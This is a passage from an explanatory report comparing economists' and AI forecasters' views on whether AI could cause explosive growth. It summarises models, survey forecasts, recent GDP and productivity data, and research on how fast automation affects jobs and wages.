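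The original 1% produces almost another 1%, and at 13.3% automation it produces a full 1%. Beyond that, each round of the loop is bigger than the last. Automating hardware research has by far the largest effect. In this simplified version, automating a task there counts five times as much as automating one in ordinary production. It counts about ten times as much in the calibration by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

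Growth speeds up even before the feedback loop reaches the threshold where it outweighs diminishing returns. In one model, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. But crossing the threshold doesn't make output explode immediately. That could take many decades if the loop is only slightly stronger than diminishing returns.

In a faster example, AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. Software research alone contributes 1 to the simplified condition, which is exactly the threshold, and the other sectors add about 0.33. Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this case, based on recent trends in AI, reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation leaves out the weak links that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, so it shows what the feedback could do without them and isn't a forecast for the early 2030s.

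### Which assumptions divide the two sides?

Davidson and colleagues' 13% figure depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Each automated task then keeps its share of the economy however cheap it becomes, so adding AI workers keeps raising output. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 13% of tasks free gives a one-time increase in output of at most 32%. The same amount of automation can therefore produce explosive growth or a modest gain, depending on an elasticity that economists can't yet measure well for AI.

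| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | Well below one | One in the main result, with an extension that includes bottlenecks |
| Speed of automation | Follows the history of American business or of the computer industry | Set as an assumption, with software research fully automated in the fastest example |
| Research | One stock of ideas improves productivity throughout the economy | Software, hardware and general technology improve separately and help one another |
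| AI workers | Part of ordinary capital | A separate workforce that grows with investment, better chips and better software |

The evidence on elasticity favours Jones and Tonetti. They cite a 2025 estimate by Young that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5. This isn't quite the elasticity between tasks, because firms can change which tasks they automate, but it is consistent with the history of computing. Davidson and colleagues also think bottlenecks are important, but they argue that AI could take over new tasks quickly enough to make up for them.

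In the task model with σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output quadruples each time the share of work that still needs people falls by half. If each halving takes 30 years, output can grow by 4.7% a year. If it takes ten years, growth can reach 15% a year, and if it takes two, output can double every year. For growth to keep accelerating, the halvings have to come ever faster, even though AI will probably have done the easiest tasks first.

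History is a weaker guide to the speed of automation than to elasticity. A loom or a spreadsheet automates a narrow set of tasks, and people have to invent another machine for the next set. Human-level AI could learn many different jobs and help to automate the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that companies have the most to gain from automating bottlenecks, so they would aim their research there. Jones and Tonetti don't allow for this, because in their model new ideas improve productivity across all tasks. The model also has no separate feedback loop for AI research. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model.

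Even very good research might not remove some weak links. AI can't create more land, and a government can take years to approve a power line even if an AI designs it quickly. People may also prefer a human teacher or priest to a more capable machine. Weak links could also make accidents and attacks worse. Jones notes that when every part of a system is essential, damage to one part can be very harmful, so an attacker with AI could do serious harm long before AI had automated enough work to make everyone rich.

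The two sides have moved closer in some respects but remain apart in others. Anton Korinek, one of Davidson's co-authors, now works at Anthropic, as Jones does. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, includes an extreme case with 15% growth. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups disagree less about AI than about what they believed before they considered it. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs strong evidence to expect a break. Someone who starts from recent AI progress expects it to extend beyond the software industry unless there is strong evidence that it won't.

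Spending data could provide some of that evidence before growth changes much. As AI gets cheaper at a fixed set of tasks, the share of income spent on those tasks should stay the same if the elasticity is one, and shrink if the elasticity is below one. Economists would have to follow the same tasks over time, because total spending on AI could rise just because AI had taken on new ones.

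## What growth rates do forecasters expect on each path?

Economists can get almost any growth rate from a model by changing how quickly firms automate tasks and how easily one task can replace another. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports what economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public expect of the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Each person gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts that assumed slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and few expected anything close to explosive growth.

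### Who answered, and what they had to imagine

The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average to complete. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

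Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3% finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names. Weighting the answers by experience and region corrects for some of these differences, but people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may still think differently about AI from other experts.

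The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. A skill counts only if AI performs it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than any freelance engineer |
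| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Every group thought the rapid scenario the least likely. Superforecasters gave it 13% and the public 18%.

These probabilities are already dated, because the best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from freelance projects, has risen from 2.5% to 41% since the survey opened. Respondents might now think rapid progress more likely, but their answers suggest that this would barely change their growth forecasts.

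### Growth of 2.5%, or a little more

These are the median forecasts of yearly growth, averaged over five years:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

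In their summary, Karger and colleagues report that experts in general expect growth of "around 4%" by 2050 in the rapid scenario. This is higher than the economists' 3.5% because the other experts expect faster growth.

The median economist would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point even if rapid progress were certain. With that extra growth, the economy would double in 20 years instead of 28, and output in 2050 would be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The American economy has grown this fast before, averaging just over 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, though the population was growing faster then.

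*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, reports that the economists' reasons for not forecasting faster growth included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several economists doubted that any rich country could sustain double-digit growth. People with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

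The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for growth in 2045–2049 ran from 1% to 7%, which includes both stagnation and a boom unprecedented in modern America. Combining all the AI experts' ranges gives at least a one-in-ten chance of 10% growth or more. Karger and colleagues counted everything above 10% as 10% in that calculation, so it doesn't show whether those experts were thinking of 11% or 50%.

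### Fewer people in work

The survey's main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall, and to 55% in the rapid scenario. AI experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the rapid scenario, at 54% and 54.6%.

Much of the decline would happen without rapid AI progress because the population is aging. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' rapid scenario with their slow one, in which participation still falls to 59.2%. The difference is 4.2 points, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. The estimate is rough because the slow scenario also includes some AI and the population will probably grow.

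The typical economist also gave a wide 80% range for labor force participation in the rapid scenario, from 45.5% to 61%. The economists' combined answers put the chance of a rate below 45% at about one in seven. Yet their median forecast for unemployment was only 6%. People who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could look healthy while millions of people left the workforce.

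In the rapid scenario, economists expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, office jobs to stay at about 20%, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%. Superforecasters thought office jobs would shrink too, to 16%, and AI experts expected 18%. Economists also expected the share of the country's wealth owned by the richest tenth of households to rise from 71% in 2023 to 80%, a level last seen in 1939.

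About 72% of the economists favoured more support for retraining, but only 14% favoured a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The economists thought retraining would raise labour-force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario in 2030, less than half of the 2.2 points by which rapid progress lowers it compared with slow progress. They gave the retraining policy only a 10% chance of being adopted.

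### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI will be. A small calculation shows how this can happen. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of about 7% to 20%. If two economists at opposite ends of that range both expect the scenario to add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If both instead give it a 14% probability, but one expects it to add nothing and the other expects it to add ten points, their forecasts differ by 1.4 points.

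This goes against Tom Cunningham's view that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive. However, the survey may understate disagreement about AI. Its scenarios stop in 2030, so respondents had to decide for themselves what AI could do in the late 2040s. If an AI expert expects superintelligence by 2035 and an economist expects AI to stay roughly where it was in 2030, they would give very different growth rates for the same scenario. The analysis would count this as a disagreement about economics.

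The forecasts fit that explanation. In the rapid scenario, economists' and AI experts' forecasts differ by 0.4 points for 2025–2029 and by 1.8 points for 2045–2049. Forecasts also tend to diverge over longer periods for other reasons, so the wider gap isn't proof.

None of the scenarios includes a jump to superintelligence. Even the rapid one, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks, is closer to the start of a takeoff than to its end. The economists were therefore not asked about growth in a fast takeoff, and their 3.5% is not a forecast for one.

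### From almost nothing to 30% a year

Published estimates vary far more than the survey's medians. Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collects 14 of them. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and the highest is that world output will grow by 30% a year. Some of the gap arises because the estimates measure different things, such as productivity in Europe and output worldwide, but most of it comes from differences in the forecasters' methods.

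Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumes that AI will cut the labour costs of these tasks by an average of 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, he estimates a total gain of about 0.7% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different figures from the research literature into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a *year*, nearly ten times as much.

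This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs, because it includes savings on existing tasks but leaves out any new ideas that AI might discover. It is a reasonable way to estimate the value of current chatbots in today's offices, but it isn't much use for studying a takeoff.

The 30% figure comes from GATE, the Epoch AI model that also predicts 23% growth in 2027. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which is used to train AI that can do more tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in more computing power. The model assumes a planner who sets investment over time to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. According to Cunningham, this planner would have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, not far below US annual output.

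GATE's default result is better read as the growth that might be possible if everyone invested as though full automation were certain. No real investor would do that without knowing the technology would work. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, about half of whom worked in industry, gave a median forecast of 5.3% growth a year even in the rapid scenario. That is well below the 10% to 30% or more that people who work in AI are often thought to expect. Some well-known figures do expect much faster growth. In a talk described in almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Tamay Besiroglu, who helped to build GATE, gave the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who predicts triple-digit growth once AI can replace human labour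 across the board. Besiroglu also cited a survey in which leading growth economists expected about 2% a year over the coming century.

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, and on firms using it. Karger and colleagues told respondents to allow for regulation and slow adoption, so the two forecasts could differ a lot even if the forecasters agreed about the technology.

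### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

In November 2026 Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve, described three ways in which AI might affect the economy. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) reports that he called them illustrations, not forecasts, and he attached no growth rates to them. Warsh uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Rugaber's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) reports that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use that term.

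In the best case, AI raises productivity, workers and owners both gain, and growth stays above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In another case, growth is also above average, but automation displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs, so unemployment rises. In the last case, AI disappoints after years of heavy investment. Share prices fall and the economy slows, then eventually recovers without the productivity gains investors had paid for.

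Warsh thinks AI could differ from electricity or the combustion engine because it might help to produce ideas. He cited estimates that American research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by even more. If that continues, AI would have to add a great deal of research just to keep growth at its current rate.

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who helps lead the Federal Reserve's task force on AI, expects less. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, quotes him predicting that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed". He argues that regulation and weak competition will keep AI from transforming health care, education and housing, which are among Americans' biggest expenses. At the same event, the head of a large health system said that AI note-taking already saved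 some of its doctors two to four hours a day. That suggests regulation is less of an obstacle to AI that helps doctors with paperwork than it would be to AI that replaces them.

### The estimates side by side

Few forecasters use the terms fast takeoff, gradual takeoff and near-human plateau, so the first column gives only the closest match.

| Path | Estimate | Horizon | Yearly growth | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
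| AI automates few tasks, no takeoff | Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | 0.07 points extra | Forecast |
| All possibilities combined | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2045–2049 | 2.5% | Forecast |
| Human-level AI or better by 2030, then unspecified | The same economists | 2045–2049 | 3.5% | Forecast that assumes a scenario |
| Human-level AI or better by 2030, then unspecified | AI experts in the same survey | 2045–2049 | 5.3% | Forecast that assumes a scenario |
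| Rapid AI progress with slow economic effects | Moll and Imas | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% | Forecast |
| Gradual takeoff with enormous investment | GATE | By 2035 | 30% (world) | Model scenario |
| Fast takeoff | Davidson and colleagues, with software research fully automated | Within six years | Rises without limit | Model scenario |
| Not specified | Warsh | None given | Above average in two cases, a slowdown in the third | Illustrative scenarios |

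The high growth rates in the table come from models that assume rapid automation, while the forecasts are all 5.3% or lower. Quoting GATE's 30% beside the economists' 2.5% therefore compares what could happen under certain assumptions with what people think will happen. The table has no forecast for a fast takeoff or for a near-human plateau that lasts for decades.

### Why don't the two sides converge?

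Epoch AI built GATE partly to help economists and AI developers understand each other. In 2025 it said the debate had shown "no sign of convergence". AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the dispute to whether AI will learn to do work that has no clear measure of success, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate research. It compares Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% with the 18% yearly growth in a scenario by Korinek and Suh, and calls this a 25-fold difference. But Acemoglu's figure is a total for ten years, so the yearly difference is more than 200-fold.

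AI Frontiers suggests watching wages to find out which work AI can do. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds steady, that would suggest Acemoglu is right that AI can't do the harder tasks. If pay differences between occupations shrink quickly, AI is probably learning those tasks too. The first result would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because Korinek, who expects AI to do easy tasks first and harder ones later, would also expect copywriters' pay to fall before nurses'.

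The other tests have a similar problem with timing. When AI Frontiers published the article in May 2026, firms' use of AI was still below 10% in most sectors, and research productivity showed no sign of rising. The article concluded that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. But people who expect explosive growth mostly expect it after AI has automated much more work, so they would have predicted the same figures for 2026.

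Asterisk Magazine's August 2026 essay argued that when economists and technologists predict the same near future, new data can't bring them together, and their starting points matter more. Suppose one person thinks explosive growth has a 1% chance and another thinks it has a 50% chance. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. They should still be far apart afterward, with the first at about 5% and the second at about 83%.

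Historical evidence doesn't show which starting point is better. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that growth has accelerated before and that some Asian economies reached double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. He considers this a good reason to give explosive growth some chance, but points out that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution haven't caused it. Whether AI would be different depends mostly on whether it can replace the people who invent new technologies, which none of those earlier technologies could do.

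### What do the latest figures show?

American growth looks strong at the moment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

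One quarter's growth is weak evidence of a trend. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) first put growth in that quarter at 3.4%. The later revision of 0.9 points was almost as large as the difference between economists' overall forecast for the late 2040s and their forecast for the rapid scenario. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports growth of 0.1% in early 2025, 4% in the next quarter and 0.2% at the end of that year. In his October 2026 press conference statement, Warsh put growth in the first half of 2026 at 2.4%. Growth over the last four quarters was about 2.3%, slightly below the 2.5% that most groups in the survey forecast for 2025–2029.

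Productivity, or output per hour worked, shows a similar pattern. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But over the whole year it rose by only 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. Warsh said in November that productivity growth had been reasonably strong in recent quarters but had not moved to a lastingly higher rate.

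These figures rule out explosive growth having already started. If output were growing by 30% a year, it would rise by nearly 7% every quarter, which would be obvious even in the first estimates, before any revisions. Telling 2.5% annual growth from 3.5% is much harder. If growth in a typical year differs from its average by about two points for reasons unrelated to AI, it would take around 16 years of data to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence.

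We also can't tell from current figures which of Warsh's scenarios is under way. Business investment, led by technology, is a historically high share of GDP, but a boom like this could come before either lasting growth or a crash. It would also be consistent with a fast takeoff in 2028, because automated research can't raise growth until AI has automated research.

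## What happens to jobs and wages when automation is sudden?

Suppose AI eventually does half the work that accountants do today. If this takes 30 years, firms can shrink the profession by hiring fewer graduates as older accountants retire. If it takes two years, many accountants lose their jobs at once and compete for whatever vacancies exist. The profession ends up the same size either way, but far more people lose years of income if the change is fast.

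Displaced workers need time to retrain and look for work. New kinds of jobs appear slowly, and firms take years to build the workplaces and equipment that make people productive in them. How much these delays matter depends on whether AI leaves any well-paid work for people to move into.

### Does slower automation help workers?

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) describes an economy as a group of islands, each representing an occupation or part of an industry. At first everyone earns the same wage. Then a technology arrives that can do the work on some islands, and it gets cheaper over time. Workers there can't charge more than the technology costs, so their wages fall with its price. Wages on the other islands rise because the economy as a whole is more productive. Each year a fixed share of the workers on the disrupted islands moves to the others, and in the long run everyone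 earns more than before.

The harm depends on how fast wages fall compared with how fast workers can leave the affected jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of Americans in routine jobs, the kind machines can most easily take over, moved out each year. At that rate, it takes about 26 years for half of them to leave. If technology cuts the wage in such a job by a third over five years, 87% of the original workers are still there when the wage reaches its lowest point, compared with 34% if the same cut takes 40 years.

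In the model, even the fairly gradual automation of the late twentieth century reduces these workers' income by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and their income does not recover until 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a tax on automation technology of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995, declining to 1% by 2020, would have prevented any overall loss to them. The tax declines because it helps only people who are still in the affected jobs, and fewer remain each year.

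This is an argument for slowing adoption rather than invention. A small tax deters firms only from using machines that are barely cheaper than workers, so the economy loses little, and the government can hand out the revenue. Slower invention makes every machine more expensive, including those that save the most, and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to American automation and to competition from Chinese imports, and they found no benefit from slower technological progress in either case, even without a tax.

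They assume that the government can't compensate displaced workers directly, because it can't tell who lost income to technology and who lost it for other reasons. If it could, it would do better to compensate them and leave technology untaxed. The assumption has been realistic so far. A study they cite found that for each dollar of income American workers lost to foreign trade, the programme meant to help them paid out less than one extra cent.

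Lehr and Restrepo also assume that some islands escape disruption. A takeoff that ended with AI able to do every job would break this assumption, since workers who retrained would find AI doing their new jobs too.

As long as such islands exist, faster retraining could justify faster change, but retraining would have to be much faster than in the past. Colombia began cutting its tariffs in 1990 and reduced them by more than a third within two years, which exposed protected industries to foreign competition. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers left those industries at about 3% a year. Cuts that fast would have been justified only if about 20% had left each year.

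Beraja and Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too quickly for economic efficiency, even if fairness is set aside. Displaced workers lose income early in the transition, when they can't borrow enough to get by, and firms ignore this harm. In Levy Yeyati's model in *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up looking for work. Fast automation of an ageing workforce then does more damage than the separate effects of speed and age combined, because so many people need help at once.

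### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that includes unemployment and tracks displaced workers month by month. They built it for the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. About 62% of American workers in the model have cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The rest have jobs such as building, cleaning and driving. The model assumes that AI can do only cognitive tasks.

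How much work AI does depends on what it can do and how often people use it. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 80% of cognitive work by 2030 and people use it for 60% of that, so it does nearly half of all cognitive work.

AI can either automate a task or augment the worker who does it. When it automates a task, all the money that used to pay the worker goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper. When it augments a worker, the worker keeps the task and does it faster. The work becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, which uses up about half of the time saved. The other half reduces the number of people employers need.

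New tasks for cognitive workers can replace some of those that AI takes over. The model adds one new task for every two that AI automates in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme scenario.

When employers need fewer cognitive workers, they can cut pay or jobs. Korinek and colleagues assume that pay adjusts slowly, each year closing half of the gap between the current wage and the wage at which employers would keep everyone. Until it has adjusted, employers have more staff than they want, and they start by not replacing people who leave. In normal times, about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave each month in the model, so employers can shrink this workforce by about 7% a year without layoffs. They lay people off only if they need to shrink it faster.

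People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups, but their chances are much worse outside their own. In the modest scenario, which follows past American data, searching in the other group is 17% as effective as in their own. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because many people would be looking at once for jobs that employers had not yet created.

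| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks that AI automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
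| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by little more than 1% a year, so employers can manage most of the decline by not replacing people who leave. In the extreme scenario it falls by more than a fifth, mostly after 2027, which is too fast to avoid large layoffs.

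In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly as much as they would without AI, because they receive 45% of a larger economy instead of 60% of a smaller one. The owners of capital therefore receive the entire gain. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up for the cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Such a transfer would be roughly as large as US spending on Social Security and Medicare combined, and no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

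The split between lower pay and lost jobs is very uncertain and depends on how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario adjusted at once, they would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took about seven years to adjust halfway, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, and those still in work would earn 3% more than without AI.

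These scenarios don't isolate the effect of speed. The extreme scenario has 7.5 times as much AI work as the modest one, but it also has a larger share of automation, no new tasks and a harder job search. Korinek and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by changing only how readily investors supply capital. With the same AI as in the extreme scenario, average wages end up 30% above the no-AI path if firms can get all the capital they want at the usual return, but 9% below it if capital responds only weakly to higher returns. A fast takeoff makes the second result more likely because it leaves little time to build up capital.

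The model leaves out robotics, and the 34% rise in other wages depends heavily on this. If robots improved as fast as office software, displaced office workers would have far fewer jobs to move into. The model also leaves out slumps in demand, in which people who lose their jobs spend less and cause others to lose theirs. Both omissions make the extreme scenario look better for workers than it probably would be. But the model may overstate the unemployment rate, because nobody in it gives up looking for work, whereas the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect many people to do so.

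Research feedback is also weak in the model. AI adds a little to the general stock of ideas, but those ideas don't improve AI, so growth can't become explosive. Even the extreme scenario therefore looks more like the rapid arrival of human-level AI than a fast takeoff to superintelligence.

### Why can wages rise and then collapse?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches the ability to do every task. In the model, machines can do all tasks up to a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it.

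When machines are plentiful but can do only a few tasks, automating one more raises wages, because the economy makes better use of its machines and needs human work to go with the extra output. But automation also pushes workers into the shrinking set of tasks that machines can't do, and the more people do those tasks, the less an extra worker adds to output. As automation continues, this second effect eventually outweighs the first, and wages fall.

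If firms instead invest in more machines without automating more tasks, workers become scarcer relative to machines, and wages rise. Wages therefore depend on how quickly firms automate tasks compared with how quickly they accumulate capital.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the amount of capital added can determine whether automation lowers wages. Machines start out doing 61% of tasks, and workers receive 66% of income. Applying the model's equations to these figures gives a 17% fall in wages if machines' share of tasks rises to 70% and nobody adds any capital. With 20% more capital, wages stay the same, and with 50% more, they rise by 24%.

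The faster automation happens, the faster investors have to provide that capital. Korinek and Suh compare a path on which machines can do every task within 20 years with one on which they can do so within five. On the 20-year path, the share of tasks machines can do takes nearly five years to rise from 61% to 70%, so capital has to grow by about 4% a year to keep wages steady. On the five-year path, the same rise takes 14 months, and capital has to grow by more than 16% a year.

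| | 20-year path | Five-year path |
|---|---|---|
| Wages at first | Rise slightly | Little time to rise |
| When wages collapse | Before full automation | After about three years |
| Wages after the collapse | Equal to what a machine earns for the same work | The same |

A slower path to full automation therefore gives workers more years of good pay, but it doesn't change the level their wages eventually reach. People could use the extra years to save, buy shares in the companies that own the machines, or vote for an income support system. On the five-year path, a government would have to design that system within a single term of office.

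The speed of automation matters more to the direction of wages if AI never takes over every task. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a rapid burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks for people. Wages collapse almost as they do on the five-year path, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes more generally that wages may fall if automation happens too quickly, "even if full automation is never reached".

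Rising wages are also weak evidence that wages won't suddenly fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time machines do 91%.

A government could prevent the collapse by limiting automation. On the 20-year path, a government that cared only about wages would start slowing automation after 14 years. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all the output that full automation could have produced. The limit has to be permanent because workers in Korinek and Suh's model have no other jobs to move to, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's tax can be temporary because their model includes such jobs.

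Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages start rising again, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income. If production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, so the model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

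Their dates are also probably too early. The model assumes that firms can use existing capital for any newly automated task straight away, but a firm can't turn a delivery van into a data centre. In a version where each task needs its own equipment, people go on doing newly automated work until firms have built enough of that equipment. The model has no unemployment, because wages fall as far as necessary to keep everyone in work. In practice, a collapse this fast would probably also cause mass unemployment.

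### Has AI started to displace workers?

The strongest evidence of displacement so far concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of experienced workers had remained stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it, and employment changed more than pay did.

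Part of the 16% relative decline could come from growth in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these jobs disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales, and got similar results when they left out technology companies. They can't completely rule out that firms cut junior hiring in the same occupations at the same time for another reason.

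The AI employment gap for young workers is still growing, but gradually. Smith (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that it had reached 19% in the August 2026 update. This fits the early part of a gradual takeoff, in which employers reduce their staff by hiring fewer beginners. It would also fit a plateau in AI capabilities near human level if the gap soon stopped widening.

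French data show a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms. Lehr and Restrepo's argument would lead us to hope for this combination in a gradual transition, since it gives people already in work time to adjust, but it hurts those trying to get their first job.

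Unemployment figures show less of an effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used an American household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. A broader rate that also counts people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't rise significantly either. This fits Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario better than the other two.

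Fairlie and Wu's result is consistent with the payroll data. Suppose a quarter of new graduates would normally go into exposed jobs, and employers now hire 19% fewer of them for those jobs. About 5% of graduates would have to look elsewhere. If four out of five of them found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss. Some of those who found work would be in worse jobs than they had trained for, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

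The evidence on pay is harder to interpret. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but little change in pay. One possible reason for the difference is that Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where stable employment among experienced workers can hide job losses among young workers.

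Falling pay with stable employment resembles the flexible-wage version of Korinek and colleagues' model. However, the match is poor because the model predicts most of the damage in management, professional, sales and office jobs, while Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners.

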